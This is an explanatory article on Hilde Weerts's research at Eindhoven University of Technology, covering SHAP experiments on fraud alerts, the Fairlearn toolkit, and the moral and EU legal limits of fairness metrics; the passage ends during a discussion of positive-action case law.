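# Hilde Weerts: career and research on algorithmic fairness at Eindhoven University of Technology

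## Education, posts and early research on explaining predictions

Hilde Weerts is a Dutch machine learning researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. She works on algorithmic fairness. She studies whether computer systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job interview or a visit from a fraud inspector put some groups at a disadvantage, and what the makers of these systems can do about it. Most of her earliest papers were instead about how to explain a model's predictions to the people who have to act on them, and whether such explanations help those people.

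Weerts has a background in industrial engineering and computer science, according to *Hilde Weerts*, her speaker biography for SciPy 2021, a conference on scientific computing in Python. She was an intern at Columbia University in 2018, and her 2019 papers still list a student e-mail address at TU/e. By 2021 she was an AI engineer at the university, combining research, software and teaching. She held the same post in July 2023, when she gave an interview for *The future of AI*, part of a series on Cursor, the university's news site.

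She did her doctorate alongside that job and completed it with honours in May 2025. In Cursor's *Home Stretch*, she called already having a post as a research engineer a luxury, because she could design the project herself without the temporary contract and strict deadlines that doctoral candidates often face. Her research took her out of computer science and into philosophy and law. At the time she had applied for an assistant professorship at TU/e. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* records that she had one in Mathematics and Computer Science by April 2026. A commission from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights prompted that article. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, written for the commission, Weerts (2026) assessed quantitative methods for measuring and preventing discrimination.

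The bibliographic page *Hilde J. P. Weerts* lists 17 papers from 2017 to 2024, and their titles show a shift from explanations to fairness. Two 2019 papers deal with fraud alerts and explanations. From 2021 onwards, nearly all the papers concern fairness, including work on the open-source toolkit Fairlearn and on EU non-discrimination law, though a 2022 paper is about how data scientists understand explanations.

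Mykola Pechenizkiy, a collaborator of Weerts, holds the Data Mining chair at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e). The university lists his interests as predictive analytics, data that change over time, and discrimination-aware analysis, and names Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, among his industrial partners. He and Weerts worked with others on a 2017 paper about exceptional model mining, a technique that searches a data set for subgroups that behave unusually. In 2019 they wrote the two papers on fraud alerts with Werner van Ipenburg of Rabobank. Weerts also studied the tuning of machine learning models with Joaquin Vanschoren of TU/e and Andreas Müller of Columbia. Vanschoren leads a group that builds open-source AI systems, according to the university.

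Weerts and Pechenizkiy were also the general chairs of the fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, held at TU/e from 30 June to 2 July 2025. The workshop covers fairness in the context of European law and society, and it takes papers from lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Weerts, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2025) report in *Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (EWAF’25)* that it drew a record 96 submissions. The organisers accepted 69: 15 of the 30 full papers and 54 of the 66 extended abstracts. The programme leaned towards the welfare state, with a panel of campaigners on the profiling of citizens and a working session on a technical specification for the Dutch government's risk-profiling algorithms. Weerts is the first-named editor of the proceedings, PMLR's *European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

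### Classifiers, errors and discrimination

Most of the systems that Weerts studies are classifiers, which are models trained on past examples to sort new cases into categories such as "invite" or "reject". The outcome that a classifier's makers train it to predict is called the target variable, and it often stands in for something harder to measure. Weerts told Cursor that engineers can establish objectively whether a train has broken down, but that it is harder to establish objectively whether a person is, or will be, a good employee. A firm that wants to predict this must use a substitute, such as its own past hiring decisions.

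Amazon's recruitment model selected men's résumés more often than women's because its training examples came mostly from men, who already made up most of the workforce. Weerts told Cursor that removing gender from the data does not solve the problem. Membership of a "women's chess club" on a résumé was enough to serve as a proxy for gender.

Several statistics describe how a classifier treats a group. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs and that half of each group would do the work well. The classifier selects 50 men, of whom 40 are suitable, and 30 women, of whom 25 are suitable. The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier selects, which is 50% for men and 30% for women. The false negative rate is the share of those who should be selected (here, the suitable applicants) whom the classifier rejects. It is 20% for men (10 out of 50) and 50% for women (25 out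 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of those who should not be selected (here, the unsuitable applicants) whom the classifier selects. It is 20% for men (10 out of 50) and 10% for women (5 out of 50). A group fairness metric compares one of these statistics between groups, for example by taking the 20-percentage-point difference in selection rates.

"Positive" here means only that the algorithm selects the case. In hiring, selection benefits the applicant, so a false negative harms them. In fraud detection, a false positive harms an innocent person because selection leads to an investigation.

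The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, which are personal traits such as sex or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group and has no objective justification, meaning that the rule does not serve a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. Weerts gives the example of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which used an algorithm to look for students who wrongly received the grant for those living away from home. Students in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents were more likely to be checked. Both features are relatively common among students with a non-Western migration background, so the agency checked that group significantly more often.

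### Which settings are worth tuning

As an intern in 2018, Weerts worked on building classifiers. Many classifiers have hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training starts, and searching for good values takes computing time. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) measured the loss from leaving one hyperparameter at its default while tuning all the others, which they called the tuning risk.

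They tried two kinds of model on 59 data sets: random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes. To find a default, they ran 1,000 random configurations on each data set, kept the ten best and took the most common value, always leaving out the data set they would later test it on. A default passed if the typical error was less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than after a search of 100 random configurations. Most settings passed, but the exceptions included C and gamma, the two that govern the shape of a support vector machine's boundary. A fixed default for gamma raised the error by 46% on average, compared with 5% for a default that depended on the number of input variables.

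Some default settings even beat tuned ones, which cannot happen if the search is thorough enough, so Weerts and colleagues rightly concluded that 100 tries were too few. The study also left out 14 relatively large data sets, mostly because they took too long to run. Its advice is therefore safest for someone with modest data and limited computing power.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

A random forest may contain hundreds of trees, and nobody can tell by reading them why it flagged a particular transaction. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a method for explaining individual predictions. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the input variables as the players and the difference between the model's score for a case and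 its average score (the base value) as the winnings.

For a model with the set of inputs $N$, $n$ in number, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score to expect from the model when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change that input $i$ makes when it joins the inputs in $S$, and the fraction weights these changes so that every order of joining counts equally.

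For example, a model might use two inputs, education and working hours, to predict whether someone has a high income. Its average score is 0.20. One person's education alone raises the score to 0.40, their working hours alone raise it to 0.30, and both together raise it to 0.70. Education adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.30. Working hours add 0.10 or 0.30, which averages to 0.20. The two contributions sum to 0.50, the difference between the average score and the person's final score. With five inputs there are 120 orders to average over, and Lundberg and colleagues devised a faster exact method for models made of decision trees.

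These contributions show how the model calculated its prediction. A wrong prediction comes with a SHAP explanation just as tidy as a right one, so readers have to notice for themselves when something looks odd. In 2019, few people had tested whether they do.

### The alert-processing experiments

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested SHAP with 159 participants, nearly all of them students. The task imitated the work of a fraud analyst or doctor checking alerts from a classifier. Participants saw only cases that the model had labelled positive and had to separate the true positives from the false ones. They always saw the input values, the model's confidence score and its average score, and sometimes also a SHAP chart.

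In the first experiment, a random forest used five variables from census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 participants were undergraduates in an introductory machine learning course. They judged each of ten alerts twice, first without the SHAP chart and then with it. Accuracy was 59% without the chart and 61% with it, over 978 pairs of answers ($p = 0.346$). Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers added an equivalence test, which showed that the difference was reliably smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.81 with SHAP and 4.74 without.

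The evidence for that equivalence has weaknesses. Someone who has just judged a case may stick to their answer when the chart appears, which would hide an effect. The test also treats the 978 pairs as independent, although each student supplied about ten of them, so it probably overstates the precision. The effort comparison left out two alerts that participants had found significantly easier than the others with SHAP, and this omission raised the average effort for SHAP.

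The second experiment avoided repeated cases. It used data from two Portuguese secondary schools, and a random forest predicted from 13 variables whether a pupil would pass mathematics. The 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students with some knowledge of SHAP, were randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups judged the same two sets of pupils, but one group saw SHAP charts only for the first set and the other only for the second, so nobody judged the same pupil twice. Beforehand, 20 students had marked which facts about a pupil they thought made a positive label more or less likely. Weerts and colleagues used these answers to measure how far each SHAP explanation agreed with human intuition, because they expected an explanation's usefulness to depend on how reasonable it looked.

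Again the charts made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, and agreement with intuition did not change that. But the evidence is weaker than in the census experiment. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so the charts could be of sizeable benefit or harm. The timing data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical model, so the experiment could not establish whether SHAP makes people faster.

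After the census experiment, groups of students explained in writing how they had told good alerts from bad. They relied first on the facts of the case and next on the model's confidence score. They took a sensible-looking SHAP chart as support for the prediction and mentally adjusted the score when the chart looked odd. Their reliance on the score worried the researchers because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. For example, of the cases that a model scores at 80%, the share that turn out positive may be far from 80%.

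In the school experiment, the charts changed what participants paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants with a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. Similar shifts occurred in five of the fourteen cases. The explanations therefore changed how people reasoned, but the experiments found no evidence that they made people's judgments more accurate. An organisation that asked its staff whether they used the charts would have heard that they did, and might have concluded that the charts worked.

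The experiments showed that an explanation with a sound mathematical basis is not necessarily useful to the person reading it, but it is unclear how far the results apply to a bank. Students given five columns of census data have little expertise to apply to an explanation, and even thirteen columns may be few enough to understand without help. The researchers wanted to repeat the experiments with more variables.

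### Similar past cases as evidence

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) started from that disappointment in a companion paper the same year, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. They argued that knowing why a model raised an alert may not be enough to judge whether the alert is right, and proposed showing the analyst what had happened in similar past cases. If most similar transactions turned out to be harmless, the alert deserves less trust.

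Their method first retrieves the $k$ past cases with known outcomes that are most similar to the alert, where the analyst chooses $k$. It then shows the alert and these cases as points on a two-dimensional plot, with similar cases close together and the past cases coloured by their true outcomes. The analyst can quickly see whether the alert is among frauds or false alarms.

The definition of "similar" matters because two nearly identical transactions can take quite different routes through a model. If a decision tree first splits on whether the amount exceeds $10,000, for example, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 land in different branches even if they match in every other respect. The researchers therefore compared cases by their SHAP values as well as by the facts of the transactions. By the SHAP measure, two transactions are close when the same inputs pushed the score up or down by similar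 amounts. Two further versions compared the facts but gave more weight to those with more influence on the model's score, either on average or for the alert in question.

To choose between these versions they simulated an analyst. The imaginary analyst's confidence that an alert is genuine is the share of neighbours whose true class is positive, with each neighbour weighted by the inverse of its distance $d_j$:

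$$c = \frac{\sum_j y_j/d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the neighbour's true class is positive and 0 otherwise. With a fraud at distance 1 and harmless cases at distances 2 and 4, the confidence is 1/1.75, or 57%, whereas a plain count would give 33%. The researchers trained a random forest, let it raise alerts on data that it had not seen, and checked whether the simulated analyst or the model's own confidence score did better at ranking genuine alerts above false ones.

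The simulated analyst mostly beat the model's score on three of the four data sets, including real fraud data from a major Dutch bank. On the census data it did worse, except within a narrow range of $k$. Similarity in SHAP values was the best basis on every data set except one about customers who leave a company. On the fraud data, the analyst typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model's score, which counts against the older idea of showing an analyst only the most similar case. Ignoring the distances always gave the worst results, which is a good argument for drawing the map instead of printing a list.

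The simulated analyst is a second classifier that predicts from nearest neighbours. It had an advantage over the random forest because the store of old cases included labelled examples that the forest had not trained on. The simulation therefore shows that the map contains useful information, but a person might still misread it, just as the students with SHAP charts had gained no measurable benefit from the information in them.

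Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried a dashboard with the confidence score, the SHAP chart and the map, and thought aloud as they used it. On average, they rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 and its ease of use at 5.96. From their remarks, Weerts and colleagues inferred that the map visualized hunches the analysts already had about which fraud rules to trust. The researchers expected the map to help most with alerts for which an analyst had no hunch yet, which is common when a bank keeps retraining its models. In these sessions, they did not test that expectation or measure whether the map helped the analysts judge alerts more accurately.

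## Fairlearn and teaching how to assess fairness

From 2021, much of Weerts's work on fairness went into Fairlearn, an open-source project for data scientists who want to check whether a model harms some groups more than others. It consists of a Python library and teaching material. Weerts is one of the project's maintainers, who review and approve changes, but she did not found it. She is also first author of *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), the paper in the Journal of Machine Learning Research that describes the project.

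### From research code to community project

Miroslav Dudík of Microsoft Research started Fairlearn in May 2018 to accompany *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), in which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed how to train a classifier under a fairness constraint. Dudík, Hanna Wallach and their collaborators then tried to bring the method to industry. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, they found that the situation the method was designed for was fairly rare. Practitioners usually had more basic problems to solve first, and they commonly needed a way to assess fairness. Assessment therefore became a central part of the library.

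Microsoft staff expanded Fairlearn in the second half of 2019. The technical report that set out its scope in May 2020 had nine authors, and Weerts was not one of them. The project moved to independent governance in 2021. According to notes of Fairlearn's community calls from July 2021 to June 2022, Weerts proposed features that a rival toolkit already had and brought in students, one of whom worked on fairness metrics for rankings. By 2023 she was one of six maintainers.

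### Comparing groups

To assess a model, the user supplies its predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and chooses a statistic. A tool called MetricFrame calculates the statistic for each group and compares the results.

Suppose that a model screens CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and invites 600 of the men and 330 of the women. The selection rates are 0.6 and 0.33, which gives

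$$\text{difference} = 0.6 - 0.33 = 0.27 \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{0.33}{0.6} = 0.55$$

A woman is 55% as likely as a man to get an invitation. Demographic parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups, so the difference between them would be 0 and the ratio 1. It helps to look at both. If the model invited 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference would be only 0.01, but men would still be twice as likely to get an invitation.

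These numbers don't show whether the model rejected women who would have done the job well. If 60% of the men and 33% of the women are suitable, a perfect classifier would produce these rates. If 60% of both groups are suitable, the model rejected at least 270 of the 600 suitable women. Even a count of "suitable" applicants may only reflect the opinions of past recruiters.

Weerts works through a similar case with invented data in her online course book. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, a hiring model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. She compares applicants with the same score on a job-related test to see whether the scores explain the gap. Among those with the highest score, the model selects 56% of men, 35% of women and 23% of non-binary applicants. This gap is wider, so the test does not explain the difference, although the 23% figure is based on only 22 people.

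Selection rates are often uncertain because groups are small. Selecting three out of five men and one out of three women would give almost the same rates as the 2,000 CVs above. In another tutorial, *Measuring Group Fairness*, Weerts examines COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The largest gap in selection rates between racial categories is 0.52, but one of the two groups involved has only 11 members. Fairlearn can estimate the uncertainty by recalculating the gap on data sets drawn at random from the original. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.38 to 0.82. Merging small groups would narrow the interval but could hide differences between people who face different kinds of discrimination.

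### Two ways to reduce a gap

Fairlearn also offers methods of fairness-aware machine learning, which change the data, the training or the decision thresholds to bring a fairness metric closer to a target. The method from the 2018 paper changes the training. For demographic parity, it looks for the classifier $h$ that solves

$$\min_h \; \text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_a(h) - s(h)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every group } a$$

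where $s_a$ is the selection rate of group $a$, $s$ is the overall selection rate and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted deviation. In the CV example the overall rate is 0.465, so each group is 0.135 away from it. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 would allow a gap of up to 0.10 between men and women.

An ordinary learning algorithm cannot handle such a constraint, but many can give some training examples more weight than others, so the method turns the constraint into weights. Suppose that every mistake loses one point and that, because too few women are being invited, the method adds a bonus of 0.3 points for inviting a woman. If a woman's label is "invite", inviting her is now better than rejecting her by 1.3 points, so her example gets a weight of 1.3. If her label is "reject", rejecting her is better by only 0.7 points, so her example gets a weight of 0.7. If the bonus has to rise to 1.2, inviting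 the woman labelled "reject" is better by 0.2 points, so the method changes her label to "invite" and gives her example a weight of 0.2. Men's examples receive the opposite adjustment.

The method trains a classifier on the new weights, measures the remaining gap, adjusts the bonus and trains again. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from these rounds. As Fairlearn's *Mitigation* warns, the same data can therefore produce different predictions at different times, which a rejected applicant might find hard to accept.

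The second method, ThresholdOptimizer, sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. If a model scores every CV from 0 to 1 and applicants with at least 0.5 are invited, lowering the cut-off for women to 0.4 and raising it for men to 0.6 might bring both selection rates to 45%. The algorithm searches for the cut-offs that satisfy the constraint and maximise another measure, such as accuracy. This avoids retraining, but each decision requires data on the applicant's sex. A woman who scores 0.45 would also be invited while a man with the same score would be rejected, which raises moral and legal objections that Weerts later took up in her doctoral research.

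Both methods target a metric that very different decisions can satisfy. An employer could equalise the CV rates by inviting 270 more women, rejecting 270 more men, or picking the extra women at random. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* reminds users that pushing an unfairness metric towards zero does not make the results fair.

### Teaching the social side

Fairlearn describes fairness as a sociotechnical problem because harm depends on both the model and the people and institutions around it. For example, a judge who sees a risk score still decides whether to detain the defendant. If judges follow the scores for some defendants and ignore them for others, treatment may be unequal even when the scores have equal error rates.

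The Fairlearn project judges a system by the harm it does, whatever the cause or intention. It concentrates on allocation harms, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources, and quality-of-service harms, in which it works less well for some people. Sometimes the right response is not to use the system at all. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that the project avoids the word "debiasing" for its own functions, and Weerts and colleagues argue that nobody can fully remove bias from a system. In 2021, the maintainers decided to rename a technique from "adversarial debiasing" to "adversarial mitigation".

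Fairlearn presents its teaching material alongside the instructions for the code, so that someone looking up a function also comes across the social questions. One lesson covers the "portability trap", the mistake of using a model in a setting it does not suit. A model for screening nurses may fail in information technology, where the required skills and the mix of men and women are different. In January 2022, interns documenting the project's standard example data sets concluded that people probably should not use them, and the project wanted at least to describe the risks.

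*An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (Weerts, 2021), a set of lecture notes, covers much of this material. The notes list six types of harm, including procedural harm, such as giving people no way to appeal a decision. They also compare group fairness with individual fairness, the idea that a system should treat similar people similarly. Individual fairness avoids relying on averages, but it requires a definition of "similar", and there is no obvious way to choose one.

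The most useful part of the notes traces unfairness to its sources. If a company hired few women, its recruiters may have undervalued them, or unequal opportunities may have left fewer women with the right training. The hiring data look the same in both cases, although the remedies differ. The choice of target variable can also do harm. One American system used the cost of patients' care to estimate their medical needs. Less money had been spent on African-American patients because they had poorer access to care, so the system underestimated how ill they were. The notes reached readers outside the university. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), hosted on Amsterdam's open research platform, credits Weerts for its definition of algorithmic fairness.

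In 2021 Weerts also taught an online SciPy tutorial, "Fairness in AI Systems: From Social Context to Practice using Fairlearn", with seven others, including Dudík and Wallach. The tutorial used data on hospital readmissions. In a later call, Fairlearn contributors considered these data more authentic than those in another of their case studies, but they thought the prediction task was somewhat artificial. They also wanted more room for discussion next time. The data set now has its own page in the Fairlearn user guide.

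### Finding groups that a model serves badly

MetricFrame compares groups that the user has already chosen, and many comparisons use only final decisions. Suppose two people both fail to repay a loan, and a model had put their risk of default at 0.9 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classified both correctly, but its score for the second person was much less informative. Log loss captures this difference. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the loss is 0.11 for the first prediction and 0.51 for the second.

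Dubowski, Weerts and colleagues (2024) built a visual tool, the *Subgroup Harm Assessor*, that searches for subgroups whose log loss differs from that of others. It then uses SHAP to divide the loss among the input variables. A user might learn, for example, that credit history greatly improves predictions for most people but barely improves them for young people. This would suggest collecting better information about young applicants, which changing the decision threshold cannot supply. SHAP charts did not measurably improve people's judgments in Weerts's earlier alert-processing experiments, so this tool also needs testing with users.

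### Can fairness be automated?

Weerts returned to her early interest in tuning with a paper on automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches for the best model type and settings for a task. Some researchers had added fairness metrics to that search. In *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023), Weerts, Florian Pfisterer of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, and colleagues asked to what extent fairness could be automated this way. Weerts and Pfisterer contributed equally to the paper.

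Weerts and colleagues saw several advantages in automated search. Fairness work takes less effort with it, and it can prevent technical mistakes. Earlier research had also found that tuning ordinary models could match or beat algorithms designed for fairness. A search can also show people the available trade-offs. For example, one model might have 90% accuracy and a selection-rate gap of 0.20, while another has 88% accuracy and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better in both respects, so people have to choose. A third model with 87% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 can be discarded, because the second is both more accurate and has a smaller gap. Weerts and colleagues preferred this approach to fixing a maximum gap in advance, because a fixed limit doesn't show how accuracy would change if the gap were slightly larger or smaller.

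They nevertheless answered no to the question in the title. AutoML mainly builds models, but harm can arise before and after that stage. For example, a municipality can use machine learning to look for benefit fraud or to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. That choice may matter more than any setting of the fraud model. Users may also trust an automated result too readily, so the researchers suggested building in friction to make them stop and think, and warning them when a group is too small to assess.

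Weerts and colleagues were equally critical of how their own field measured progress on fairness. Seven of the nine AutoML papers they tabulated had tested their methods on the same census data set, Adult, and none had used more than four data sets. They refused to endorse such tests as evidence of progress.

Their argument relies partly on AutoML's narrow scope, and that part will weaken as software takes over more of the work. Their point about values is more durable, because searching for the best fraud model cannot show that fraud was the right problem to work on.

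### The box-ticking objection

A toolkit can make it seem enough for an organisation to calculate one ratio and publish a good result. In the CV example, the ratio of 0.55 is well below the 0.8 in the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from American employment law that people often treat as a general pass mark. Weerts and colleagues object to this use because the rule covers only a narrow area of that law and does not translate easily into a fairness metric.

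The Fairlearn project responds that its metrics are a starting point for investigation. In February 2022 its contributors discussed a report that had praised the project for not fixating on the four-fifths rule, though users expected a fairness toolkit to include it. They decided that the documentation should explain why Fairlearn does not support such thresholds. Weerts's course material likewise recommends looking at the figures for every group before reducing them to one number. The AutoML paper adds that refusing to quantify fairness would leave current practice unchanged.

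This is a good reply for a careful user, but it depends on people reading the guide. According to their notes, contributors who discussed experimental methods in December 2021 preferred putting caveats in the documentation to having the software display a warning. Someone who copies a single line of code may never see those caveats, and an organisation that wants a certificate can ignore them.

The project remained active in 2025 and 2026. One of its maintainers presented it at EuroPython's *Fairlearn* (2025) session in July 2025. Its website lists nine maintainers, including Weerts. piwheels' *fairlearn* lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 in June 2026, a slower pace than in 2020, which had seven releases. Work on version 0.15.0 has begun, according to Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide*.

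## Doctoral research on when fairness techniques are justified and lawful

If a hiring model selects too few women, Fairlearn can move the cut-offs until the selection rates for women and men match. In her doctoral research, Weerts asked when this is morally justified and whether EU law allows it. She worked on the moral question with Pechenizkiy and Lambèr Royakkers, also of TU/e, and on the legal one with lawyers in France, Denmark and Britain.

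### When a fairness metric becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. If inspectors judge a school by its exam results, for example, its teachers may stop teaching anything that is not in the exam. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argued that fairness metrics are particularly prone to this because each is a simple stand-in for a complicated moral idea.

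Weerts and colleagues first had to work out when a fairness metric measures something morally important. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) had argued that this depends on what causes the gap between groups, such as unequal opportunities or biased ratings. Weerts and colleagues added that it also depends on how the decision affects the person. For example, an interview benefits any suitable applicant, but a preventive treatment with severe side effects benefits only people who would otherwise fall ill.

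Suppose injustice has left one group without access to nutritious food, and 20% of its members will develop a disease, compared with 10% of another group. A perfect classifier would select exactly these people for treatment. Demographic parity, with 15% of each group selected, would deny treatment to a quarter of those who need it in the first group and expose healthy people in the second to side effects. The metric is easier to defend when everyone selected benefits and the groups would have been equally suitable given the same chances.

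When the gap arises because the model is less accurate for one group, equalised odds is a better candidate. It requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group. Enforcing it can lead to levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

Suppose a training course has room for everyone who qualifies. Two groups have 100 qualified applicants each. The model wrongly rejects 10 people from the first group and 30 from the second, so the false negative rates are 10% and 30%. If it rejects 20 more qualified people from the first group, both rates are 30%. This closes the gap by taking places from 20 people, without giving a place to anyone in the second group.

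In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published an algorithm that can have this effect, and Fairlearn offers it as ThresholdOptimizer. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it cannot make the scores more informative. If the scores are less informative for one group at every cut-off, the algorithm can equalise both error rates only by deciding some cases in the other group by lottery. In the illustration, a lottery that rejected two in nine of the first group's 90 successful applicants would close the gap. Two identical applicants could then get different decisions, and the algorithm does not limit how many people enter the lottery. Weerts told Cursor that such a model produces equal outcomes mainly because it works equally poorly for all groups.

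The levelling-down argument is much weaker when places are scarce. If the course had only 160 places, moving ten of them from the first group to the second would give 80 qualified people from each group a place. Weerts and colleagues accept this, and suggest that past injustice might give the second group a moral claim to those places. The limit is serious because job interviews, the standard example in the field, are usually scarce. Weerts and colleagues also describe a case in which separate cut-offs work well. If managers underrated all women by about the same amount, a lower cut-off for women would correct the error. The paper gives good reasons to check what a metric stands for before enforcing it, but its simplified examples cannot show how often enforcement does harm.

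### Fairness metrics and the EU legal test

Weerts then examined whether a metric can show that a system is lawful. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis et al., 2023) compares fairness metrics with how the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reasons about discrimination. Weerts shared first authorship with Raphaële Xenidis, a legal scholar at Sciences Po in France.

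One of their examples is *Kalliri*, a case about a rule that police applicants had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. A court first checks whether the case concerns a protected characteristic in an area that the law covers. Sex discrimination in employment qualifies. Income is not a protected characteristic under the EU directives, so an algorithm that treats poor people badly does not violate them on that ground alone. The court then asks whether the decision was made on grounds of the characteristic. The height rule did not mention sex, so the CJEU treated it as potential indirect discrimination.

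The claimant must next produce enough evidence to suggest that the rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage. In *Kalliri*, the CJEU found that the height rule disadvantaged far more women than men. The burden of proof then passes to the employer, who can offer an objective justification. The police might argue that officers need to be strong. But if a fitness test served that aim and excluded fewer women, the height rule would not be necessary.

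Fairness metrics fit best where a claimant must show a disadvantage, since comparing selection rates is one way to do so. They cannot settle the matter even there, because the CJEU rarely relies on statistics and has set no general threshold. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had been employed for the two years needed to claim compensation for dismissal. The CJEU said that this did not appear to show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women qualified. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, but a company cannot conclude that the same ratio would be acceptable for its own hiring model.

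The size of a gap also does not show how the gap arose. In *YS v NK*, a man challenged a cut to large pensions that affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, thought this reflected existing inequality, because men still earned more and held more management posts. A metric would show only a gap that disadvantaged men.

Metrics help least with objective justification. A company may defend its hiring model by pointing to its accuracy, but if biased managers supplied the labels, high accuracy means only that the model reproduces their judgments well. Choosing equalised odds over demographic parity means accepting the recorded outcomes as a reason for treating groups differently. If the groups differ in their share of positive outcomes, no useful classifier can satisfy both metrics. The law leaves judges to decide, case by case, which differences are legitimate.

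The case law is clearer about levelling down. In *Cresco*, an employer had applied a discriminatory law on religious holidays, and the CJEU ruled that it had to extend the benefit to the other workers rather than withdraw it from the favoured ones. Weerts and colleagues conclude that algorithms that create equality by taking benefits away go against the case law. That is a reasonable reading, but in *Milkova*, which they also cite, the CJEU said the duty to extend benefits lasts until new measures restore equal treatment. A legislature may therefore still be free to reduce the benefit for everyone later.

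Weerts and colleagues conclude that no metric or threshold can establish compliance, and that developers should instead explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right. But developers can explain almost anything, and without a common measure, a company can pick the metric that makes its system look best and write the explanation afterwards.

### A statistic to support the courts

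Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, had already tried to address that problem in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They agreed that judges have to interpret the law case by case, but proposed that companies and claimants give judges the same basic statistic.

They took their standard from *Seymour-Smith*, in which the CJEU said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the requirement. Courts have often looked only at the people who were harmed. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms 10 of each. The rule harms every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones, but a court looking for a clear majority among those harmed would find nothing wrong, because only half of them are Black.

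The proposed statistic, conditional demographic disparity, compares the make-up of the successful and unsuccessful groups among people who share some relevant attributes $R$. For women, there is a disparity if

$$D_R > A_R$$

where $D_R$ is the share of women among the rejected people with those attributes and $A_R$ is their share among the accepted ones.

Wachter and colleagues illustrated it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In the published figures for six departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, a disparity. But women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After adjusting for department, women were 40% of the rejected applicants and 42% of those admitted, so the disparity disappeared.

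Wachter and colleagues state that the statistic does not determine whether a disparity is illegal, and they leave the threshold and the choice of $R$ to the courts. Choosing $R$ involves most of the moral judgment. Adjusting for department makes sense if the applicants chose freely, but it hides part of the problem if schools had steered girls away from the subjects with more places. A shared statistic would make it harder for a company to hide an awkward result, but a court would still have to ask, as Weerts does, why a difference is acceptable.

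### Preventing discrimination or giving preference

A company may also break the law by closing a gap it finds, because many fairness techniques take sex or ethnicity into account, which can itself be direct discrimination. Some legal scholars therefore regard the techniques as positive action, meaning measures to redress past disadvantage, such as quotas or special training. EU law generally permits positive action without requiring it, and the CJEU is strict about quotas.

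In *Kalanke*, the CJEU rejected a rule that automatically gave a job to a woman over an equally qualified man. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson*, it struck down a university policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

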